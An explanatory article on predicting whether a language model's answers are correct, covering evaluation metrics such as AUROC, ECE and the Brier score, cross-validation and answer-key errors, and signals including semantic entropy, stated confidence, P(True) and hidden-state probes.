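# Predicting whether a language model's answers and explanations are correct

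## What is predicted and how a prediction is scored

Correctness prediction is the task of estimating whether a particular answer from a language model is right, without looking at the answer key. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its mistakes read as fluently as everything else it writes. An exam score shows how often the model is right, but not which answers to trust, and other published figures rarely help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none included a measurement of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. One of the most common tools for measuring this match comes from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts.

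### Answers, explanations and faithfulness

MedQA is a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) includes a shortened version of one question, about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart instead of two. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a past alcohol use disorder. What will further evaluation most likely show: (A) low parathyroid hormone, (B) a "double bubble" sign, (C) a deletion on chromosome 5, (D) an elongated tricuspid valve or (E) cataracts in both eyes? The accepted answer is A. The three outputs below are invented.

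| Answer | Explanation | Answer correct? | Explanation correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The heart defect, cleft palate and small jaw suggest DiGeorge syndrome, in which the parathyroid glands often fail to develop. | Yes | Yes |
| A | The mother's lithium destroyed the baby's parathyroid glands. | Yes | No |
| D | Doctors associate lithium in early pregnancy with a malformed tricuspid valve. | No | No |

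A model's final answer is correct if it matches the accepted one. Its explanation is correct if the reasons are true and support the answer. The explanation for D gives a true reason, since doctors do make that association, but the reason doesn't support D because this baby has a different heart defect.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that led the model to its answer. Neither column shows this, and it is independent of whether the explanation is true. Suppose a model picked A because of a false association between lithium and the parathyroid glands, and gave that as its reason. Its explanation is faithful but false. If the model instead picked A because the question was in its training data, and then gave the textbook account of DiGeorge syndrome, the explanation would be unfaithful even though it is true.

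Researchers can't tell which of these happened by reading the text, so they run experiments. When Bolla and colleagues gave the newborn question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it answered A and cited five concepts. They then removed the mentions of each concept from the question and asked again. The answer stayed at A without the jaw and palate but changed to B without the great vessel. By this test, three of the five cited concepts had influenced the answer. Across six models and 150 questions, the share was 23.3%. The test is rough because it is hard to know what the researchers removed for two of the three concepts that passed, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both are conclusions, and neither appears by name in the case as printed. An unchanged answer may also mean only that the remaining clues were enough.

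Some papers call an answer "faithful" when a reference text supports it, regardless of how the model reached the answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates this reference faithfulness from factual correctness. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is factual but not faithful in this sense. "Hallucination", the usual word for content that a model makes up, can mean either that the reference doesn't support an answer or that the answer is factually wrong, so a detector that looks good under one definition may look poor under the other.

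### What a predictor sees

A correctness predictor is any system that estimates P(correct | question, response), the probability that an answer is right given the question and the model's response. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition, which is deliberately broad. It covers both a formula applied to the model's own token probabilities and a second language model that takes the answer as input. The paper compares predictors given only the question, those also given the answer letter, and those given the full response, including the explanation.

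These predictors estimate different things. Suppose a model answers the newborn question ten times and picks A, the correct answer, seven times. A predictor that sees only the question has to give all ten answers the same score. The best such score is 0.7, which reflects how hard the question is for this model. A predictor that also sees the answer can score the seven As high and the other three low. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction when training models to state their confidence. It compares confidence stated before any reasoning with the model's success rate over many attempts, and confidence stated after reasoning with the correctness of that one attempt.

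Answers do vary in this way. Bolla and colleagues reworded the newborn question three times, keeping the clinical details, and GPT-4o-mini stayed with A twice and switched to C once. A question-only predictor is still useful for deciding whether to send a question to the model, but when checking an answer the model has already given, it lacks the most obvious evidence, which is the answer itself.

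### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. A predictor scores each answer, and a cut-off turns the scores into decisions to accept or reject.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Rejected | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The predictor is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is (68 + 13)/100 = 81%. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 68/80 = 85%. Its recall, the share of right answers that it accepts, is 68/75 = 91%. Although these three scores are fairly high, the predictor catches only 13/25 = 52% of the wrong answers.

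The predictor should be compared with the always-correct baseline, which accepts every answer. This baseline catches no wrong answers, yet it has 75% accuracy, 75% precision and 100% recall. The predictor's 81% is therefore a gain of six percentage points.

The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose the same predictor is applied to a stronger model that gets 95 of 100 answers right, and it still accepts 91% of the right answers and catches 52% of the wrong ones. Its precision rises to 97% and its accuracy to 89%, although the predictor has not changed. The always-correct baseline is now 95% accurate, six points better than the predictor. If a paper reports only accuracy or precision, without the model's own score, readers can't tell whether the predictor is any use.

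### Ranking and calibration

A score between 0 and 1 gives more information than a decision to accept or reject. One way to evaluate such scores is to check whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

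The example has 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. If the predictor gives one score to everything it accepts and a lower one to everything it rejects, the right answer scores higher in 68 × 13 = 884 pairs, lower in 7 × 12 = 84, and the same in the other 907. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (884 + 453.5)/1,875, or 0.71. The always-correct baseline ties on every pair and gets 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers, so it is still 0.71 for the stronger model above.

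Xiao and colleagues' results include a case where AUROC reflects information that accuracy misses. Gemma3-27B, a Google model, is right on 78.8% of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. One simple predictor uses the probability that a language model gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is right. Its accuracy on Gemma's answers was 78.9%, about the same as accepting every answer. Its AUROC was 0.71, so the scores did contain information about which answers were right, but the cut-off didn't make use of it.

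The other thing to ask is whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A predictor is calibrated if, of the answers it scores at 80%, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the score p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

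Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. The table applies all three measures to the same 100 answers, with four ways of assigning scores.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 85% if accepted, 35% if rejected | 0.71 | 0 | 0.148 |
| 95% if accepted, 60% if rejected | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.168 |
| 99% for every right answer, 85% for every wrong one | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.181 |

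If 75% of answers are right, giving every answer a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) guards against it by reporting ECE and the Brier score next to those of a constant prediction. The scores in the bottom row have the opposite fault. A cut-off at 90% would separate right answers from wrong ones without error, but the wrong answers are all given an 85% chance of being right, and the Brier score is barely better than that of the constant prediction.

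Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because a user who sees "80%" needs answers with that score to be correct about 80% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC, on the grounds that a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and a measure of quality should not depend on the scale. Ranking seems to have a practical advantage, because calibration can be repaired afterward. Anyone with a batch of marked answers can correct the bottom row by mapping its scores to new ones. Every answer in the top row has the same score, so no mapping can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

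The Brier score responds to both properties, and it splits into parts that show how:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the average. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy, and at 75% accuracy it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. The row with scores of 85% and 35% has no calibration gap and a resolution of 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.188 − 0.04 = 0.148.

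Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of the same conflict in real data. On 842 questions that small Qwen models answered correctly 28% of the time, the confidence that the models stated in words had an ECE of 0.037 after an adjustment for calibration, better than the 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But the stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate, while agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. A constant prediction of 28% would score about 0.202. Someone comparing the signals on ECE alone would therefore choose the weaker one. ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher picks. For a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, it was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten.

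For someone who has to decide which answers to use, the coverage–accuracy curve is probably the easiest measure to read. It plots the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers against coverage, the share of answers kept. In the running example, accuracy is 75% at full coverage and 85% at 80% coverage. Perfect ranking would give 94% at 80% coverage, and random ranking would give 75% at any coverage. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports one point on such a curve for short stretches of generated text, where rejecting the most uncertain 20% cut the error rate, as judged by human annotators, from 18.6% to 10.5%. Where to set the cut-off depends on how serious a mistake would be.

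### Testing a predictor on a small exam

A predictor can memorize the answers in its training data, so a fair test uses answers it wasn't trained on. Xiao and colleagues train on 70% of each dataset and test on 25%, about 3,500 answers. They use the same test questions for every model, so that no test question appears in the training data with another model's answer. Choosing the cut-off on the test answers also makes the test unfair, though less so. Researchers sometimes do this deliberately and call the result an oracle. An oracle uses information that would be unavailable in practice, so it gives an upper bound on performance.

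A professional exam may have only 100 questions, and holding out a quarter of them for testing would leave about six wrong answers to test on. Researchers therefore usually use leave-one-out cross-validation. They train the predictor on 99 answers, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each answer has been left out once.

Leave-one-out cross-validation leaks whether the held-out answer is right, because removing that answer changes the share of right answers in the training data. If 75 of 100 answers are right, holding out a right answer leaves 74 of 99 right (74.7%), while holding out a wrong one leaves 75 of 99 (75.8%). A rule that ignores the answers entirely and outputs one minus this share gives every right answer 0.253 and every wrong answer 0.242, for a perfect AUROC of 1. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect and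 still finds it with 100 cases.

The leak can also lower the score. A predictor with little useful information may simply predict the training average, which pushes its AUROC below 0.5. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes a strong downward bias of this sort in earlier experiments. One remedy is to leave out a right and a wrong answer together and compare only those two, since both predictions then come from the same training data.

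Even a clean test on 100 answers is imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 81% on 100 answers, it is 3.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from 73% to 89%. This interval includes the always-correct baseline of 75%. Comparing the predictor with the baseline on the same answers is a more sensitive test. They differ only on the 20 rejected answers, where the predictor is correct 13 times and the baseline seven. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 26% of the time, so the six-point gain could easily be luck. The share of wrong answers caught, 52%, is even less precise because it rests on 25 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 72%. Halving the width of any of these intervals requires four times as many questions.

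### Errors in the answer key

All of these measures treat the answer key as correct, but answer keys contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

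The problem is larger in older benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 such failures to a faulty question, answer key or grader, and the other four to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had it in the equivalent form √6P/18.

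Multiple-choice exams avoid that last kind of error, because grading only checks whether the chosen letter matches the answer key, but some of their questions are flawed. The physician who reviewed medical questions for *Medmarks* (2026) found one that required a missing photograph, and a dental question about blade angles whose four options were just the letters A, B, C and D.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, a test of computing medical risk scores from patient notes. The key came partly from GPT-4. They judged at least 27% of the test labels probably wrong or impossible to compute, and estimated that the original key understates the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. On 50 of the most disputed items, physicians agreed with the original label 20%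 of the time and with a recomputed one 74% of the time. The researchers chose these items because they were disputed, so the 20% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

When a model is strong, errors in the answer key can make up a large share of its apparent mistakes. If a model is right on 98 questions out of 100 and the key is wrong on three of those 98, the marking shows five mistakes, three of which are errors in the key. Such errors can reverse a conclusion about a predictor. Suppose that four of the 25 "wrong" answers in the running example are actually right. If the predictor rejected all four, its true accuracy is 77%, below the always-correct baseline, which rises to 79%. If it accepted all four, its true accuracy is 85%, because the marking had counted four correct predictions as wrong.

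## The case that a model's own signals show when it is right

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. A language model asked for the drug's target may name KRAS G12C on one run and KRAS G12D on the next, given identical instructions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and call the wrong answer a confabulation, meaning a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that had learned the drug's target should name it on every run. If learning a fact and guessing it lead to different behavior, measuring the difference can catch many errors without knowledge of the correct answers.

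The way language models learn gives some reason to expect their signals to differ between right and wrong answers. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token in a huge body of text and receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a particular token comes next in a share p of similar cases, and the model gives it probability q each time, the average penalty, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is smallest when q = p. Training therefore rewards a model for giving 70% to continuations that occur 70% of the time, and the information needed to do so should be present somewhere in its computation. Researchers have tried to extract this information in at least seven ways.

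| Signal | What it measures | Access it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The probability the model gave to the answer it wrote | Token probabilities | None |
| Consistency | The share of repeated runs that give the most common answer | Text only | Several full runs |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | Text only, or token probabilities as well | Several full runs, plus comparisons between answers |
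| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Text only | A few tokens |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer | Token probabilities | One short query |
| P(IK) | The output of an added component trained to predict success from the question | The model's weights and many marked answers | Training, then one pass over the question |
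| Hidden-state probe | The output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations | Internal activations and marked answers | Training, then almost nothing |

### The probability of the answer's tokens

A model gives a probability to each token it writes, based on the question x and the tokens before it. The log probability of a whole answer s is the sum over its tokens:

log P(s | x) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

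An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a total probability of 0.36 and a log probability of −1.02. Longer answers tend to score lower, whether or not they are right, because they have more tokens. To compensate, researchers often divide the log probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.34 here. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

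Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of these questions. The largest model was well calibrated as long as it saw lettered options and answered with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

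Those models had learned only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions trained further with rewards for helpful and harmless responses, and found that their probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Such training tends to concentrate probability on whichever response earns the most reward. Dividing every option's log probability by 2.5, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, worked as a simple fix on three different tests. With two options, this turns 99% into 86%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment could fix. Current models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

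Models that reason in writing before they answer create another difficulty. If r stands for the reasoning, the chance that the model ends up with answer a is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write as reasoning. The answer token's probability is only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. Once that reasoning has concluded that the newborn in the earlier example has low parathyroid hormone, writing "A" is little more than copying. The model will often give the letter nearly all the probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound. A model could reach A in seven runs and C in three, and still give its chosen letter 99.9% in all ten.

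The conclusion often comes early. In Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a small reasoning model gave 1,557 answers to logic puzzles, and in 56% of them it stated the correct conclusion before it reached the line for its final answer. For a model like this, the uncertainty useful for predicting correctness is about which reasoning it will write, and measuring that takes more than one run.

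### Repeated answers

Consistency measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary, as the share of M runs, with random sampling switched on, that give the most common answer. If the model answers A in seven of ten runs, its consistency is 0.7. The method takes M times as much compute as a single answer, but it needs only the model's text output, so it works on any commercial model. Even strong models' answers still vary on easy material. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%.

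Counting is harder when answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this in three steps. First, sample several answers. Second, group them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge this. Third, calculate the entropy over the groups:

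SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The full version calculates it from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. The discrete version simply uses the share of answers in the group, and it performed about as well. Suppose that ten runs on the sotorasib question give these answers, in various wordings:

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
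| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10 = 2.30 if each meant something different. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even if they all named KRAS G12C.

Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. Splits of 7–3 and 7–1–1–1 both have a consistency of 0.7, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94. On a multiple-choice exam, the answers are already grouped by letter, so semantic entropy is just the entropy of the letter counts.

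Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of 400 questions, ranging from trivia to biology and math word problems. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for predicting whether an answer was right. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691, P(True) 0.698 and a classifier on hidden states 0.687. Some of the remaining mistakes came from the grouping. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method treated these as different answers. The models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

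Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. A model can learn such errors because training rewards it for matching text that repeats misconceptions. Ten identical wrong answers have a consistency of 1 and an entropy of 0, as do ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors.

How much this matters depends on the questions. In one of Kirin's tests on logic puzzles, with four runs per question, 1,855 answers matched every other usable answer to the same question, and only 36 of them (2%) were wrong. But widespread false beliefs are unlikely to affect answers to invented logic puzzles, and they probably affect answers about medicine or history more often.

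### Asking the model

The approach that takes the least compute is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. But this rating is itself generated text, and it may depend as much on the wording of the request as on anything the model has learned. In the results from Ghosh and colleagues described earlier, stated confidence was a weaker signal than agreement among samples.

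P(True) is the probability a model gives to option (A) when it is shown a question, a proposed answer and the options (A) True and (B) False, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number. With the 52-billion-parameter model, Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores tended to be close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones.

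Models of every size were also better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. This makes sense if whatever led a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer seem plausible when the model judges it. Showing the model five of its own attempts first improved results on short answers. For example, a model asked whether James Monroe was the third US president would be shown that two of its five attempts had answered Thomas Jefferson. P(True) then partly reflects how consistent the model's answers are, but this requires extra runs.

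P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added a component to the network that outputs one number, and trained the whole network to make that number match the share of the 30 answers that were right. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864 and calibration was very good. The table shows results on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code.

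| Test task | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier | Wider training: AUROC | Wider training: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Some of the ability carried over to new tasks, but not reliably. The Brier score of 0.431 on story completion is much worse than the 0.25 from giving every question a 50% chance of being answered correctly. Even with wider training, the weakest result was on math word problems, the only one of these tasks left out of training.

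In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the trained confidence followed the model's actual accuracy. In other domains, it followed consistency, meaning how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. The link to consistency appeared early in training, before the link to accuracy, and held across datasets.

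If this holds more widely, one query to a model trained to report its confidence would give roughly the same information on unfamiliar questions as a batch of repeated samples. But the training would not help detect errors the model repeats every time, except on subjects where someone has already graded its answers.

A quick experiment by Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) gives another reason to be careful with self-reports. Recent leading models underestimated their own capabilities, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score on a general capability index as Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier model. The models barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and write code to test themselves. Variengien suggests that they may judge themselves more from text about older models than from their own record. This is only indirect evidence about stated confidence,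 because estimating one's general ability is a different task from judging one answer.

### Reading the hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe turns this list h into a probability with a weighted sum:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w and b are learned from graded answers. This method is appealing because the hidden state may contain information that doesn't appear in the output. For example, a model might represent a question as unfamiliar but still write a fluent answer because its training rewarded answering.

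In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), probes applied before a model had written any tokens separated known facts from facts that the model got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUROCs were 0.953 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.923 and 0.890 for two larger Gemma models, compared with at most 0.58 for the length of the question alone and at most 0.60 for the popularity of the subject. The task was easier than the one a user faces because it left out the questions in between.

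*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied the same idea to programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted 444 problems that come with automatic tests, and its first attempt passed on 178 (40%). Di Cicco trained a probe on the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The probe was trained on 80% of the problems and then predicted which attempts at the other 20% would pass. Its average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881.

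Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might partly have been measuring length. To remove this effect, Di Cicco fitted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state as a straight-line function of prompt length and subtracted the fit:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × length)

A probe trained on the remainder still reached 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

Difficulty could explain much more of the probe's success. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well the difficulty level alone would predict success. The study also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so a probe could do well by recognizing problems that need long solutions. The probe could still help to route problems, as any question-only predictor could. But an experienced programmer reading the problems could perhaps sort them about as well, so the probe is weaker evidence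 that the hidden state shows anything about what this model knows.

Kirin's study tests the difficulty explanation. It mainly uses Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions, each of which lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Earlier versions took the hidden states from all the text before the final-answer line. As the 56% figure shows, that text often already contained the answer, so the probe may have been assessing a stated answer instead of predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The new version uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and leaves out any response that states an answer within them. Every excerpt is the same length, so the probe can't use response length as a clue.

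Kirin ran the test on two sets of questions. The second had 1,164 new questions, all from the two hardest levels, and Kirin decided how to analyze the data before generating it.

| Test | Baseline AUROC | Hidden-state AUROC | Gain from adding hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, against token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, against token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
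| Second set, against token confidence and six facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The six facts included the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and even which option was correct, so the last baseline is hard to beat. The gain over it is about a third of the gain over token confidence, and the interval includes zero. The result also depends on how ties in the data split are broken. When Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of breaking them, the interval excluded zero in 16.

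Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs from the second set, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%, compared with 52% for the baseline. So the hidden states contain information besides the question's difficulty, at least on this task.

Kirin then looked for what the probe was detecting. In 78% of the pairs in the second set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. It seems to have picked up signs that the model was reaching a conclusion too quickly.

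Those signs were also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word counts in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs. The within-question result also did not clearly extend beyond the first model and task. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on grade-school math and 57% on a sister version of the model, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance.

Other recent papers report similar results. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to a predictor that already used the model's output raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gain was below 0.005 on a second task, where the output alone was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found accuracy gains of about three percentage points or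 less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a baseline with ten features of the visible answer matches or outperforms hidden-state probes in ordinary text generation.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* also gives a theoretical reason for small gains. The model itself decides whether to refuse a question, so its computation must represent that decision somewhere. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, and the model need not represent it. The counterargument is that a model can represent part of the relevant computation without using it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives the example of a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared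 with 0.59 for the model's own output. On paths too long for the model to follow, there was almost no signal for the probe to detect.

A small gain may still be worthwhile because a probe takes so little compute to run. When Kirin used a probe on the reasoning before the final-answer line to decide which 70% of answers to keep, 92.6% of the kept answers were right, compared with 88.4% when the selection used surface features such as length and token confidence. The probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable once four finished answers were available to compare, but it can warn of a likely error before the model has written most of its response.

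### Calibration of current models

The technical reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration measurements, so the evidence on leading models comes from separate benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks use the model's stated confidence, which requires no access to its internals.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

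Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A harder baseline for the best models is to state their own overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so this would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which shows that its confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Part of that ability may be recognizing the questions that nobody could answer, which is easier than noticing a mistake on an ordinary question.

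The same models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI asks each model for its confidence and calculates a calibration error like ECE, but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. In the company's February 2026 results, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 46% of the questions with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 34% with an error of 46 points. Opus's stated confidence could therefore have averaged as high as 80%.

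Errors in the answer key make these figures look somewhat worse than they should. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question is scored as overconfident. But this affects only part of the exam and can hardly account for gaps of 46 to 50 points. The results more likely differ from ConfidenceBench's because calibration depends heavily on the questions. A model can more easily identify a question it has no means of answering, such as the color of a kiosk, than an error somewhere in a long chain of expert reasoning.

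Anthropic and Google have since replaced both of these models. The available figures for newer models mostly concern whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures this. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 news report, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the test for recalling facts but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not have the right one. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

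If that figure is representative, some current models are good at declining to answer when they lack a fact. But declining is a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't show whether a model's confidence is calibrated. Artificial Analysis (2026) has begun to reward calibrated confidence in the headline score of another index, which gives the most credit to answers that are both right and confident. So far that index covers specialized decision-making models, not general chatbots.

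## The case that errors in the explanation give away a wrong answer

Repeated sampling misses the errors that a model makes every time, but the model's explanation may still reveal them. A reader without the answer key can't directly check whether A is right, but can look up some of the smaller claims in the explanation. For the newborn question, the reader could check in a medical textbook whether the parathyroid glands fail to develop in DiGeorge syndrome. If false explanations usually come with wrong answers, checking the explanation can help predict whether the answer is right.

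If all the reasons in an explanation are true and together imply the answer, the answer must be true. So a wrong answer always comes with a false reason or with reasons that don't imply it. But a right answer can also come with false reasons, and the value of checking explanations for errors depends on how often that happens.

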